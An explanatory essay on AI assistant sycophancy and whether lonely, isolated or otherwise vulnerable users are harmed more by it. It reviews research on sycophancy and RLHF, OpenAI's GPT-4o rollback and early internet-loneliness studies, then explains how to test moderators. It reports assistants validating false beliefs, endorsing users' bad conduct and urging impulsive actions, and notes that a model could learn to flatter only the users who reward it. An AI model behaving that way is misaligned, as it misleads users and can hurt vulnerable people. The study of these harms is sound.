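# Which users are most vulnerable to agreeable AI assistants, and should safeguards differ between users?

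## What makes an assistant agreeable, and what makes a user vulnerable?

AI assistants are programs that converse in ordinary language. The best known, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which are neural networks that developers first train on vast amounts of text to continue a passage, and then train further to be useful in conversation. People ask them to write computer code and summarize meetings, and also to advise on personal decisions such as whether to leave a partner. These assistants still tend to side with the user, accepting mistaken claims, praising weak work and approving of plans that a frank friend would question. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, meaning a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user when the facts do not warrant it.

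Many people can shrug off an assistant's agreeableness. The worry is about those who perhaps cannot: lonely or isolated people, people with mental illness, the young and the old. "Agreeable" and "vulnerable" each have several meanings, and which ones we use affects whether these groups are in fact harmed more and, if so, whether they should get a different assistant from everybody else.

### Agreement, approval and warmth

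The simplest kind of sycophancy is agreeing with a false claim. For example, a user asks for the capital of France and adds "I think the answer is London", and the assistant agrees. Researchers can measure this easily because they know the right answer. They ask the same question with and without the user's mistake and count the extra errors.

Most personal questions have no agreed correct answer to check a model against, so *ELEPHANT* (2025) introduced the idea of social sycophancy, the excessive protection of a user's "face", sociologist Erving Goffman's word for the self-image a person wants to keep up in company. One test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. When the crowd had judged that the poster did behave badly, eight language models still approved of the behaviour in 42% of cases on average, with a range from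 18% to 65%. The crowd can be wrong, but a model that sides with the poster this often adds little to what the poster already thought. On general requests for advice, models endorsed the user's actions 47% more often than human advisers did, according to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the preprint of work that Cheng and colleagues later published in *Science*.

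Warmth differs from sycophancy because an assistant can say "That sounds exhausting, I'm sorry" without being less truthful. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a reply is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions. The user gives a cue, such as a belief or a flattering view of themselves, the reply shifts towards that cue, and the shift makes the reasoning worse by dropping a correction, a doubt or an alternative. Suppose a user writes that her sister is trying to ruin her wedding. Sympathising with her stress is not sycophantic under this rule. But if the assistant starts planning how to handle a hostile sister after hearing only the user's account, it meets all three conditions, even if the sister later turns out to be hostile.

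It is disputed whether developers can make an assistant warm without also making it sycophantic. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models on conversations whose replies they had rewritten to sound friendlier. The warm versions were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's false belief. Their error rates were also higher, by 7.4 percentage points on plain questions and 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. Training on curt, neutral rewrites of the same conversations had no comparable effect, which suggests that the warmth itself was the cause.

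Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained models on a similar body of conversations without changing the tone, and reliability fell about as much as it did with warm rewriting, or more. They argue that casual chat is the wrong training material for factual tests. When they matched the material to the tasks and varied the tone by subject, most of the decline disappeared. Model size may explain part of the conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their neutral comparison on three large models, while at least two of the three models in the reply have only 8 billion parameters, and small models lose skills more readily in retraining. The reply's evidence is also weaker on sycophancy than on accuracy, because its models chose the sycophantic option more than 90% of the time on the main test both before and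 after training. Most likely, warmth and agreement come together unless a developer works to separate them, and separating them is feasible, so a safeguard against sycophancy need not make the assistant cold.

People are also not good at spotting uncritical agreement, which is the part of agreeableness that matters. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 participants read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. The ratings fell into three clusters: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. Participants trusted obsequious chatbots less. Uncritical agreement did not lower trust, and participants who saw more of it also tended to see more empathy. They were reading somebody else's conversation, but there is little reason to expect the person receiving the agreement to be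 more suspicious of it.

### Why training on approval rewards agreement

Sycophancy often grows stronger in the stage of training that uses human judgements. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any reply by how well it predicts people will like it. The developer then trains the assistant to produce high-scoring replies more often. If people tend to choose the reply that takes the user's side, the reward model learns to score replies higher for doing so, and the assistant learns to take the user's side more often.

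Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show mathematically in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* how training can turn raters' modest preference for agreement into a strong tendency in the assistant. In the simplest case, where all agreeing replies share one score and all corrections share another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{\beta g}$, where $g$ is the agreement score minus the correction score and $\beta$ measures how hard the developer optimises. If a model initially endorses a user's mistake 20% of the time and $g = 1$, training raises that rate to 40% with $\beta = 1$ and 65% with $\beta = 2$.

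Reward models can also score correction above agreement. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user states or hints at a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. On questions where correction scored higher, stronger optimisation made the assistant less sycophantic. Human feedback therefore does not inevitably make an assistant sycophantic; much depends on who gives the feedback and how. Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes explain much of the bias, it should be worst where the person who wrote the message also grades the reply. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it. Users do grade replies to their own messages when they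 press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, added a reward signal from those buttons to an update of its GPT-4o model, which it finished releasing on April 25, 2025. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, said the company had put too much weight on short-term feedback and that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

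The thumbs signal was probably not the only cause. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked good separately, and its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also saw cases where the assistant's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse, but no evidence that memory does so broadly.

OpenAI's testing of the update could have missed harm to a small group of vulnerable users. Standard evaluations looked fine. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the release checks included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users. Such a trial averages users' immediate approval, so a model that pleases nearly everyone but does lasting damage to one user in a hundred would still score very well. Worse,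 a model that can tell its users apart could in principle learn to flatter only those who reward it.

### How common it is now

Developers have since trained their models against sycophancy. The best public figures on real use come from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from distinct users, and picked out some 38,000 in which a person asked what to do in their own life. A Claude model graded these and found sycophancy in 9% of them. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so they account for about a third of the sycophantic ones. In typical cases, Claude agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or read romance into ordinary friendliness because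 the user wanted it to be there.

The sycophancy rate was also higher when users pushed back against what Claude had told them, at 18% compared with 9% when they did not. Users pushed back most often about relationships. Anthropic built training scenarios from these patterns, and its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, had half the sycophancy rate of its predecessor on relationship guidance in a deliberately hard test. Anthropic does not attribute the whole improvement to the new scenarios, because much else changed between the two models. Reducing sycophancy can also come with more negative replies. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, meaning discouraging, dismissive or moralising ones.

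The 9% is Anthropic's estimate about its own product, and comparing it with the 42% from the Reddit test wouldn't show progress. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, count five ways researchers measure sycophancy, and a rate under one can't be used to predict the rate under another. The figure has a bigger limitation for the question of who gets hurt, because it describes conversations rather than people. It can't show whether the 9% is spread evenly across users or concentrated among a few who talk about their relationships every night. Anthropic also found that 22% of people mentioned having looked for support elsewhere, from family, friends, professionals or other digital sources. The rest may have had nobody, or may not have mentioned it.

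### Companions, isolation and loneliness

AI companions are chatbot products, such as Replika and Character.AI, that offer characters for friendship, emotional support or romance. General-purpose assistants are built for tasks, but many people confide in them too. *AI Companions* (Hancock, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a report that grew out of a Stanford workshop, calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". That seems right, and it means that a rule covering only products sold as companions will miss people who treat ChatGPT as a friend.

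Isolated people and lonely people seem most likely to do this, and the two groups only partly overlap. Social isolation is observable, and means having few close ties or little contact with other people. Loneliness is the feeling of lacking connection. A widower who is content to see one neighbour a week is isolated but not lonely, while a student in a crowded dormitory can be lonely without being isolated. Asking people how lonely they feel doesn't measure how many friends they have, and a finding about one group may not hold for the other.

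### Three meanings of "vulnerable"

The claim that isolated users are especially vulnerable to an agreeable assistant can mean three things. It can mean that isolated people are already doing badly, or are likely to, whatever the assistant does (baseline risk). It can mean that they use the assistant more, or for more delicate purposes (exposure). Or it can mean that a given amount of use affects them more strongly than it affects others (susceptibility). People often switch between these meanings, but a group can rank high on one and low on another. An invented example shows how, with well-being scored from 0 to 100.

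| | Isolated users | Connected users |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being at the start | 50 | 75 |
| Hours of chat a week | 4 | 1 |
| Points lost per weekly hour | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total loss | 2 | 1 |
| Well-being afterwards | 48 | 74 |

The isolated users start out worse off than the connected ones, spend four times as long with the assistant and lose twice as much. They are also half as susceptible, meaning that they lose half as much per hour of use. This might be because an hour of chat replaces time with friends for a connected person but television for an isolated one.

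Different studies of these same people would produce correct numbers that seem to support opposite conclusions. A survey taken afterwards would find isolated users 26 points below the others, and a careless reader would blame the chatbot, though 25 of those points were there before anyone used it. An experiment that gave everybody two hours a week with the chatbot would find that connected users lost 2 points and isolated users lost 1, and a reader might conclude that isolation protects people.

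The remedies also differ. People at high baseline risk need support whoever or whatever caused their trouble, such as a route to human help, a crisis line, and extra care if they are close to a crisis. A small loss can matter a great deal to people who start low. If a score below 49 marked serious distress, the isolated users in the table would fall below that threshold, while the connected users would stay far above it.

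Where vulnerability comes from exposure, safeguards should limit use or improve the assistant's conduct in the most sensitive conversations. A cap of one hour a week would spare isolated users 1.5 points and leave connected users unaffected. To apply it, the company would need to track only time spent, without knowing anything about users' social lives. But hours are a crude measure, because two people who use an assistant for the same time can receive very different amounts of sycophancy. According to Anthropic's figures, a conversation about a relationship is far more likely to contain sycophancy than the average request for guidance, and in experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, the warm models did worst with users who sounded sad.

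Susceptibility is the meaning of vulnerability that most directly supports giving different people different assistants, with one that agrees less readily for those whom agreement harms most. In the example, connected users are more susceptible, so a special mode for isolated users would be based on the false premise that agreement harms them more per hour. The mode could still help, because it would affect four hours of use a week instead of one, but so could a change for everyone. If the developer made the assistant less sycophantic for all users and halved the loss per hour, isolated users would regain a full point and connected users half a point, and the developer wouldn't need to identify who was isolated.

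All of this assumes that each hour does harm, but the 0.5 might be a gain for someone who would otherwise have spent the evening alone.

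## Did going online help or harm isolated people?

In the 1990s, psychologists disagreed about how home internet connections would affect loneliness. Some expected email and chat rooms to give isolated people company, while others expected them to keep people at their screens and away from their friends. The debate produced three hypotheses, which researchers have since tested on users of AI companions such as Character.AI.

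### Compensation, enrichment and displacement

Social compensation is the hypothesis that people with few ties gain most from a new way to communicate. A shy man in a small town can find people online who share his illness or hobby, and he has more to gain from them than a neighbour who already has many friends. The rich-get-richer hypothesis predicts that outgoing people with many friends gain most, because they have more people to write to and know how to keep a friendship going. Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues (2001), in *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, tested both predictions on the same people.

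The social displacement hypothesis is that going online harms people by replacing more valuable social contact. An hour at the computer may replace an hour with friends, or chat with strangers may replace talk with people who know the user well. If this is the main harm, it should fall hardest on well-connected people, because they have more close relationships to neglect. Isolated people would then do better by comparison, and a researcher might report this as evidence for social compensation even if the isolated group had gained nothing. It therefore matters whether a study found that isolated people improved or only that they lost less than others.

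### The HomeNet families

The most famous evidence comes from HomeNet, a project at Carnegie Mellon University. In 1995 and 1996 the researchers gave a computer and internet access to 93 Pittsburgh families, recruited through high-school journalism programmes and community organisations. Software recorded each person's time online. Participants answered questionnaires about their mood and social life before they started and again in the spring of 1997.

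Kraut, Patterson and colleagues' *Internet paradox* (1998) reported on 169 people in 73 households. Those who used the internet more became lonelier and had more depressive symptoms. They also talked less with their families, and their social circles shrank. The effects were small but surprising, because people had mostly gone online to communicate, which usually does them good. The *New York Times* covered the study under the headline "Sad, Lonely World Discovered in Cyberspace".

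The researchers compared heavier and lighter users who had been equally lonely at the start. This accounts for loneliness that existed before the study, but not for events during it. A teenager who falls out with her friends may become lonelier and also spend more time online, and the analysis would count her as a case of harm from the internet. Every family received internet access, so the study had no comparison group without it.

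HomeNet was also a poor test of what happens to isolated people. The families began with more social contact than the general population, and in 1995 few of their friends and relatives were online. Going online could therefore disrupt their existing social lives while giving them few people to connect with. Kiesler and colleagues later wrote that a more socially deprived sample might have shown better results.

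The team surveyed the families again in February 1998 and analysed 208 people who had completed at least two of the three surveys. Most of the harm had disappeared. Heavier use was associated with rising depressive symptoms in the first 12 to 18 months, but with falling symptoms after that. Loneliness had also increased with use at first, but was no longer related to it. Only stress increased with use over the whole period.

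Kraut's explanation, in Carnegie Mellon News' *New Study Finds Internet Use To Be Less Depressing, But Stressful* (2001), was that the internet had become a better place. The number of Americans with access at home had more than quadrupled between 1995 and 1998, so the families could write to more of the people they knew. The families also had two or three years of practice by then. A study that follows the same people can't separate these explanations, because the users gained experience while the internet was changing.

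### How strong was "rich get richer"?

For their next study, the researchers wanted a true experiment, so they recruited Pittsburgh-area households that had recently bought a computer or a television. They offered free internet service to a random half of the computer buyers and gave the other half $225 instead. Random assignment would have made the two halves alike on average except for internet access, even in the quarrels and bereavements that HomeNet could not rule out.

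The comparison failed because most of the control households also went online. After six months, 84% of them had internet access, compared with 94% of the households that received it free, so the offer had changed access for only about one household in ten. If getting online had made people one point less lonely on some scale, the two groups would have differed by a tenth of a point, which is far too little to detect in a study of this size. The researchers instead pooled the two groups and examined whether people who reported more internet use changed differently over the year from February 1998. These reports agreed only moderately with the automatic records that existed for some households (correlations of 0.55 and 0.42, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

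The 446 participants mostly did well. Heavier users gained larger social circles, saw friends and family in person more often, and reported more positive feelings, but also slightly more stress. Television was the only home activity that declined overall as people gained internet access. This is evidence against the simple form of social displacement, in which time online replaces time with people.

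The researchers then looked for interactions, where the effect of internet use depends on another trait. They tested extraversion (a liking for people and social occasions) and perceived social support (a feeling that others are there to help). The table lists every significant interaction that Kiesler and colleagues report for these two traits. A minus sign means that the outcome fell more, or rose less, with internet use among people high in the trait than among people low in it.

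| Outcome | Interaction with extraversion | Interaction with social support |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.08 | none |
| Negative feelings | −0.12 | none |
| Time pressure | −0.14 | none |
| Self-esteem | 0.09 | none |
| Community involvement | 0.10 | none |
| Family communication | none | 0.05 |
| Computer skill | none | 0.10 |

The pattern for extraversion is consistent. Extraverts who used the internet more became less lonely, while introverts who used it more became lonelier, but the difference is small. Suppose that internet use makes no difference to someone of average extraversion, and that loneliness scores have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people differ) of 10 points. A coefficient of −0.08 then means that someone one standard deviation above average in both extraversion and internet use ends up 0.8 points less lonely. Someone who uses the internet just as much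 but is one standard deviation below average in extraversion ends up 0.8 points lonelier.

The evidence about people with little support is much thinner. Kraut, Kiesler and colleagues' *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002), the journal article on the same research, reports in its abstract that internet use predicted worse outcomes for introverts "and those with less support". The panel had 406 people, and many later authors cite the article for the rich-get-richer hypothesis. Yet only two of the interactions between internet use and support in the table are significant, and neither involves loneliness or depression. The team measured more than twenty outcomes, so about one significant result would be expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The researchers also suggest that one of the two, the result for computer skill, may only mean that well-supported people had someone at home to help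 with computer problems.

Neither trait is a measure of isolation. An introvert may have three close friends and want no more, and someone with a large family may feel that none of them would help. The panel supports only a modest claim about introverts in 1998, when being online mostly meant email, websites and chat rooms.

### Friends, strangers and surfing

Much of the same team soon found something close to the opposite pattern. *Effects of Internet Use and Social Resources on Changes in Depression* (Kraut, Boneva and colleagues, 2008) analysed a US survey that followed people through 2001 and 2002. About 20% of them used the internet to meet new people and talk in online groups. Doing so was associated with higher depression scores later among people with medium or high social support, but not among those with little support.

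Displacement would explain this well. People with good friends may have spent less time with them and more with strangers, while people without good friends had less to lose. Kiesler and colleagues had already pointed to a similar finding from medicine, where joining a patient discussion group could harm cancer patients with emotionally supportive spouses. In the terms used earlier, the poorly supported people were less susceptible to this kind of use. The result doesn't show that going online helped them, only that their depression did not rise as it did in the others.

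Talking with friends and family online was linked to slightly fewer depressive symptoms in Bessière, Pressman and colleagues' *Effects of Internet Use on Health and Depression* (2010), which surveyed a national panel of 740 people between 2000 and 2002. People who did this about once a day later had 0.07 standard deviations fewer symptoms than those who did it three to five days a week. The same difference in how often people looked up health information online was linked to 0.11 standard deviations more symptoms. Reading about diseases may make people dwell on their worries, but people who are already worried may also read more about diseases. Only 27% of the people who had agreed to take part answered the final survey, and those who dropped out may have fared differently.

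Studies of teenagers found similar results. Patti Valkenburg and Jochen Peter surveyed 816 adolescents for *Internet communication and its relation to well-being* (2007) and at first found that those who communicated more online had lower well-being. The direct link disappeared when they accounted for how close the adolescents were to their friends and how much they talked with strangers. *Different types of internet use, depression, and social anxiety* (2009) followed 307 Dutch adolescents for a year. Among those who thought their friendships were poor, instant messaging predicted less depression, while surfing the web predicted more depression and more social anxiety. So going online seemed to make up for these teenagers' poor friendships or make things worse, depending on what they did there.

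Burke and Kraut (2016) came to a similar conclusion after reviewing two studies, done fifteen years apart, that combined monthly surveys with logs of internet use. Talking online with friends was associated with better well-being, but talking with strangers or just reading about other people was not. Burke and Kraut presented these findings on Facebook's research site, and the conclusion suits a company that connects friends. However, it agrees with the earlier surveys, which did not come from Facebook.

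This leaves a problem for people with few friends to talk to. *The Impact of Internet use on the Other Side of the Digital Divide*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, describes the HomeNetToo project, which gave computers and internet access to 117 adults in a low-income community in the American Midwest. Over 16 months they spent an average of 43 minutes a day online but sent only about three emails a week. Their internet use had no effect on their well-being or their social lives. They were not isolated, with four close friends on average, but the researchers think many of those friends had no internet access. A means of communication is of little use to someone whose friends don't use it, and presumably of even less use to someone without friends, unless they are willing to talk to strangers.

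### Later evidence for compensation

In *Social support and digital inequality*, Rains and Tsetsi (2016) used a 2010 telephone survey of 2,255 American adults to examine whether people with small social networks miss out on less support if they use the internet. Among the 484 people who did not use the internet, those with larger networks felt they had considerably more support (a standardised coefficient of 0.23). The link was much weaker (0.06) among internet users who did not regularly use a social network site. The number of people respondents discussed important matters with also predicted emotional support among these internet users, but not among weekly users of Facebook or MySpace.

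This pattern is consistent with compensation, but it comes from a single survey, so Rains and Tsetsi could not observe anyone going online and gaining support. They adjusted for age, sex, race and education but not for health or income. By 2010, people who stayed offline were a minority who may have differed from internet users in both. A sick person with a small network and no internet connection may lack support because they are sick rather than because they are offline.

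Research that follows people over time also finds a benefit, though a weaker one. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* (2025) used four waves of data, collected over about ten years, from 1,923 Dutch adults aged 55 and over. More frequent social use of the internet predicted slightly less loneliness later (a coefficient of −0.07), and loneliness did not predict later use. The researchers expected social internet use to reduce loneliness by giving people more contact with others, but they found no evidence of this when they counted the people each participant was often in touch with. Perhaps participants kept in better touch with people they already knew, or perhaps the internet eased loneliness in some way that a count of contacts doesn't capture.

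The rich-get-richer pattern also appears in more recent research. In *Internet Use as a Moderator* (2024), a survey of older adults at one point in time, heavier internet use was associated with lower stress among those who had recently gained social resources or confidence and lost little of either. Like the American telephone survey, it can't show whether the internet use or the lower stress came first. Together, these studies don't support a general rule that isolated people gain the most or the least. There is stronger evidence that contact with people one already knows tends to help a little.

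### Estimating the effect for each person

Group averages may also hide large differences between individuals. Two equally isolated teenagers can react to the same hour online in opposite ways, and these effects can cancel out in the average. Researchers in the Netherlands have tried to detect such differences by surveying each adolescent many times and estimating a separate effect for each.

In *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (2020), Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues sent 63 adolescents short questionnaires on their phones six times a day for a week. They asked how happy the adolescents felt and whether they had used social media in the past hour, then compared each person's answers with that person's answers at other times. After browsing other people's posts and messages, 46% tended to feel better, 10% felt worse and 44% showed little or no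 difference.

Those percentages are less certain than they look because each adolescent returned only about 34 questionnaires, for a total of 2,155. Chance can easily shift a correlation based on 34 answers by more than 0.1, which was the cutoff between no effect and a weak one. Beyens and colleagues also ran six analyses to test whether the effects differed between adolescents. They examined social media overall, Instagram and WhatsApp, looking at both whether the adolescents had used each one and for how long. The effects differed significantly from person to person in only two of the six analyses.

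In a larger study, *Some socially poor but also some socially rich adolescents feel closer*, Pouwels, Valkenburg and colleagues (2021) used the same method to test the two rival hypotheses. About 25% of the "socially poor" adolescents, those who were lonely or had little support from friends, felt closer to their friends after using social media. Some socially rich adolescents did too, so each hypothesis was true of some people. But only 1 to 6% of all adolescents in the study felt closer in both the short and longer term.

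Parents or companies would probably find it difficult to identify and protect the 10% who feel worse, because susceptibility does not seem to be a lasting trait. In *Changing or stable?*, Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues (2024) gave 297 Dutch adolescents questionnaires in two three-week rounds, in late 2019 and June 2020. The adolescents' happiness in the first round predicted their happiness in the second well (a correlation of 0.73), but social media's effect on their happiness in the first round barely predicted its effect in the second (0.11). The correlation was 0.25 for its effect on self-esteem and 0.05 for its effect on closeness to friends. When the researchers sorted the adolescents by whether social media helped, harmed or did not affect their happiness, 51% changed category between the rounds, and only 3% were in the harmed group both times.

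A Covid lockdown fell between the two rounds, which may have changed what people used social media for. Some of the instability is probably also measurement error, because two rough estimates of the same person's effect will differ even if the person hasn't changed. Which explanation is right makes little difference for picking out susceptible people in advance, because a label from November would often have been wrong by June.

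### From the internet to a chatbot

The case for social compensation depended on the internet connecting isolated people with other people. Someone who joins a forum for a rare illness may make a friend there who later calls or visits. A chatbot user is talking to software, and can do so every day for a year without making a new friend. The chatbot may still help indirectly, for example by encouraging the user to join a choir or helping to word an invitation, but that depends on its advice and whether the user acts on it.

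A chatbot might nevertheless ease loneliness without reducing isolation. The closest thing to a chatbot in the older research is Shaw and Gant's experiment, *In defense of the internet*, in which participants had five online chat sessions with an anonymous partner. Their loneliness fell over the sessions, though a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that they would have felt better anyway. Still, being listened to by a stranger plausibly makes people feel less alone, and the older Dutch adults also became a little less lonely with no measurable increase in contacts. But loneliness may motivate people to seek company, so a chatbot that relieves it could leave them less inclined to do so.

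Displacement applies more directly to chatbots. If chat mostly replaces television for isolated users, they may be less susceptible per hour of use than connected ones, as poorly supported people seemed to be when they met strangers online. But a chatbot is always available and, if it is sycophantic, seldom disagrees, whereas strangers in chat rooms get bored, disagree and log off. The older studies may therefore understate how much time a lonely person will spend with a chatbot.

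The rich-get-richer hypothesis fits chatbots less well. Extraverts probably gained more from the early internet because they had people to write to and were good at keeping in touch, but people can use a chatbot without either. Early harms from chatbots also may not fade as the internet's did among the HomeNet families. If Kraut was right, the harms to those families faded largely because their friends and relatives came online, but a chatbot user gains no new company when friends start using the same chatbot.

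## How can a study show that some users are affected more than others?

To show that isolated people are more susceptible to an agreeable assistant, a study has to compare the assistant's effect on them with its effect on everybody else. Researchers in the early internet studies struggled to measure even one effect cleanly, because people mostly chose how long to spend online. A randomised experiment solves that problem, but comparing effects between groups takes far more participants than measuring a single effect, and researchers can easily draw the wrong conclusion from the comparison.

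### Potential outcomes

Suppose Maria talks to an agreeable assistant every evening for a month and ends up with a loneliness score of 60 out of 100. Without the assistant she would have scored 55, so its effect on her is 5 points. Statisticians write $Y_i(1)$ for the outcome person $i$ would have with a treatment and $Y_i(0)$ for the outcome without it, and call these the person's potential outcomes. The individual treatment effect is the difference:

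$$\tau_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$$

Nobody can observe this difference, because Maria either spent the month with the assistant or she didn't. We know the 55 only because the example is invented. Wager and Athey (2015) point out in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* that researchers therefore can't check predictions of individual effects directly against the true effects, as they could check a weather forecast against the weather. Testing Maria before and after the month wouldn't reveal her effect either, since other things in her life may have changed. The Dutch estimates for individual teenagers rest on the similar assumption that the moments compared were otherwise alike.

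Averages are easier. The average treatment effect is $E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$, the mean of the individual effects. If a coin flip decides who gets the assistant, the two arms of the trial are alike on average, and the difference between their mean outcomes is a fair estimate of the average effect. The same reasoning works within a group. The conditional average treatment effect is the average among people with particular traits $x$, measured before the trial:

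$$\tau(x) = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x]$$

In a randomised trial, researchers estimate the average effect on people with a particular trait by comparing treated and untreated people who share it. Isolated people are more susceptible if the average harm is larger among them than among connected people. An average loss of 2 points among isolated people could mean that each of them loses 2, or that one in ten loses 20 and the rest lose nothing.

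Without randomisation, researchers have to assume that people who use the assistant would have fared the same as non-users with the same measured traits if they had not used it. This assumption is called unconfoundedness. Unmeasured events, such as the quarrels that HomeNet could not rule out, can make it false.

### Testing a moderator

A moderator is a trait on which the size of an effect depends. The invented example from the first section had isolated users whose well-being fell from 50 to 48 with the assistant, and connected users who went from 75 to 74. Researchers would analyse such a trial with a regression:

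$$Y = a + bT + cM + d(T \times M) + \text{error}$$

Here $T$ is 1 for people who got the assistant and 0 for the others, and $M$ is 1 for isolated people and 0 for connected ones. The example gives $a = 75$, $b = -1$, $c = -25$ and $d = -1$. Only $d$, the coefficient on the interaction term, shows whether isolation moderates the effect. The coefficient $c$ is the difference in baseline risk between the two groups. The coefficient $b$ is the effect on connected people, not the average effect, which is −1.5 when the groups are of equal size.

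A correlation between loneliness and chatbot use can't be used to estimate $d$. Lonely people may turn to a chatbot for company, a bereavement may lead to both loneliness and heavy use, or chatbot use may make everyone lonelier to the same degree. Any of these would produce the correlation with $d$ equal to zero. In the example, isolated people chat four times as much as connected people, and that link would show up in a survey even if the assistant did no harm.

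Researchers need to measure the moderator before the trial starts. If they sort people by how lonely they are at the end, the assistant may have moved some of them from one group to the other. Random assignment also doesn't control who is isolated. Isolated participants may be older or more depressed, and one of those traits may be the real reason they are affected more. A company that only wants to know which users to protect can mostly ignore this problem, but anyone hoping to make people less susceptible by helping them find friends needs to know whether isolation is the cause.

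The answer also depends on what the researchers assign. If people use the assistant freely, isolated users chat more, so the trial measures exposure and susceptibility together. In the example, $d$ is then −1. It is +1 if everybody has to use the assistant for two hours a week, because the trial then measures susceptibility alone.

To show that one group is affected more than another, a study needs to test the difference between them directly, which is called an interaction test. A common mistake is to test each group separately and conclude that they differ because only one result is significant. For example, the harm might be 0.25 standard deviations among isolated people and 0.15 among connected people, each with a standard error of 0.10. The first result is significant, at 2.5 standard errors from zero, and the second is not, at 1.5. But the difference between them is only 0.10, with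 a standard error of 0.14, so it could easily be due to chance. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this mistake among the likely reasons why so many small studies seem to find interactions. It is also common in medicine. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies the standard guideline for reporting randomised trials, cites a survey in which 35 of 50 trial reports included subgroup analyses, but only 42% of those used an interaction test.

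### The cost of finding a difference

Even researchers who run the right test will usually have too few people. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Take a trial with $N$ people split evenly between two arms, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the outcome. The mean of each arm rests on $N/2$ people, so the standard error of the average effect is

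$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Now suppose half the people in each arm are isolated. The difference between the effects on isolated and connected people depends on four means, each resting on $N/4$ people, so its standard error is

$$\sqrt{4 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

For a trial to have an 80% chance of a significant result (80% power), the true effect, or the true difference between effects, has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. For an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations, that takes 784 people. If the effect is 0.25 in one half of the sample and 0.15 in the other, detecting the difference of 0.1 takes 12,544 people. The trial has to be $4^2 = 16$ times as big because the difference is half the size of the average effect and, in a trial of the same size, its standard error is twice as large.

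A trial of 784 people has only a 10% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1. A significant result would also be misleading, because significant estimates in Gelman's simulation average more than three times the true value. The researchers would typically report a difference of about 0.34.

The factor of 16 assumes a difference half the size of the average effect. Some readers of Gelman's post thought this assumption was arbitrary, and he agrees that other cases need smaller trials. The table shows how many people a trial with two equal groups needs for 80% power.

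| Effect in one group | Effect in the other | Difference | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.1 | about 12,500 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | about 3,100 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | about 800 |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 | about 350 |

A trial with a few hundred people can therefore show whether an assistant strongly harms half of its users and helps the other half just as much, but it is too small to show whether the assistant harms one half somewhat more. If the 406-person panel in *Internet Paradox Revisited* had been a randomised trial, it could have reliably detected only differences in effect above about 0.56 standard deviations between two equal-sized groups.

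Vulnerable groups are usually smaller than half the sample, which increases the number of participants a study needs. If a share $p$ of participants belongs to the group, the standard error of the difference is $2\sigma/\sqrt{N\,p(1-p)}$. Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 35,000 people when one in ten is isolated, and 317,000 when one in a hundred is. Researchers can avoid most of this increase by recruiting isolated people until they make up half the trial.

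A study that starts with a vulnerable group still needs a much larger sample to show that other users are affected less. Suppose a trial of 100 lonely people finds harm, and the researchers want to show that the harm is 70% smaller in people who aren't lonely. By Data Colada's calculation, they need 800 people for the same statistical power. Poor measurement raises the number further, as a commenter on Gelman's post points out. Some participants won't use the assistant as instructed and some will misreport their loneliness, and both errors affect the estimate of the interaction.

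Data from outside the trial may help. In simulations, *Robust estimation of heterogeneous treatment effects in randomized trials leveraging external data* (2025) added 1,000 outside observations to a trial and raised the power to detect a moderator by about 10 to 20 percentage points. The methods that achieved this kept false positives at the intended rate, even though the people in the outside data differed from the trial participants. Simply pooling the two datasets produced too many false positives. Chatbot companies have plenty of outside data, but a 20-point gain would raise a trial with 10% power to only 30%.

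### Causal forests

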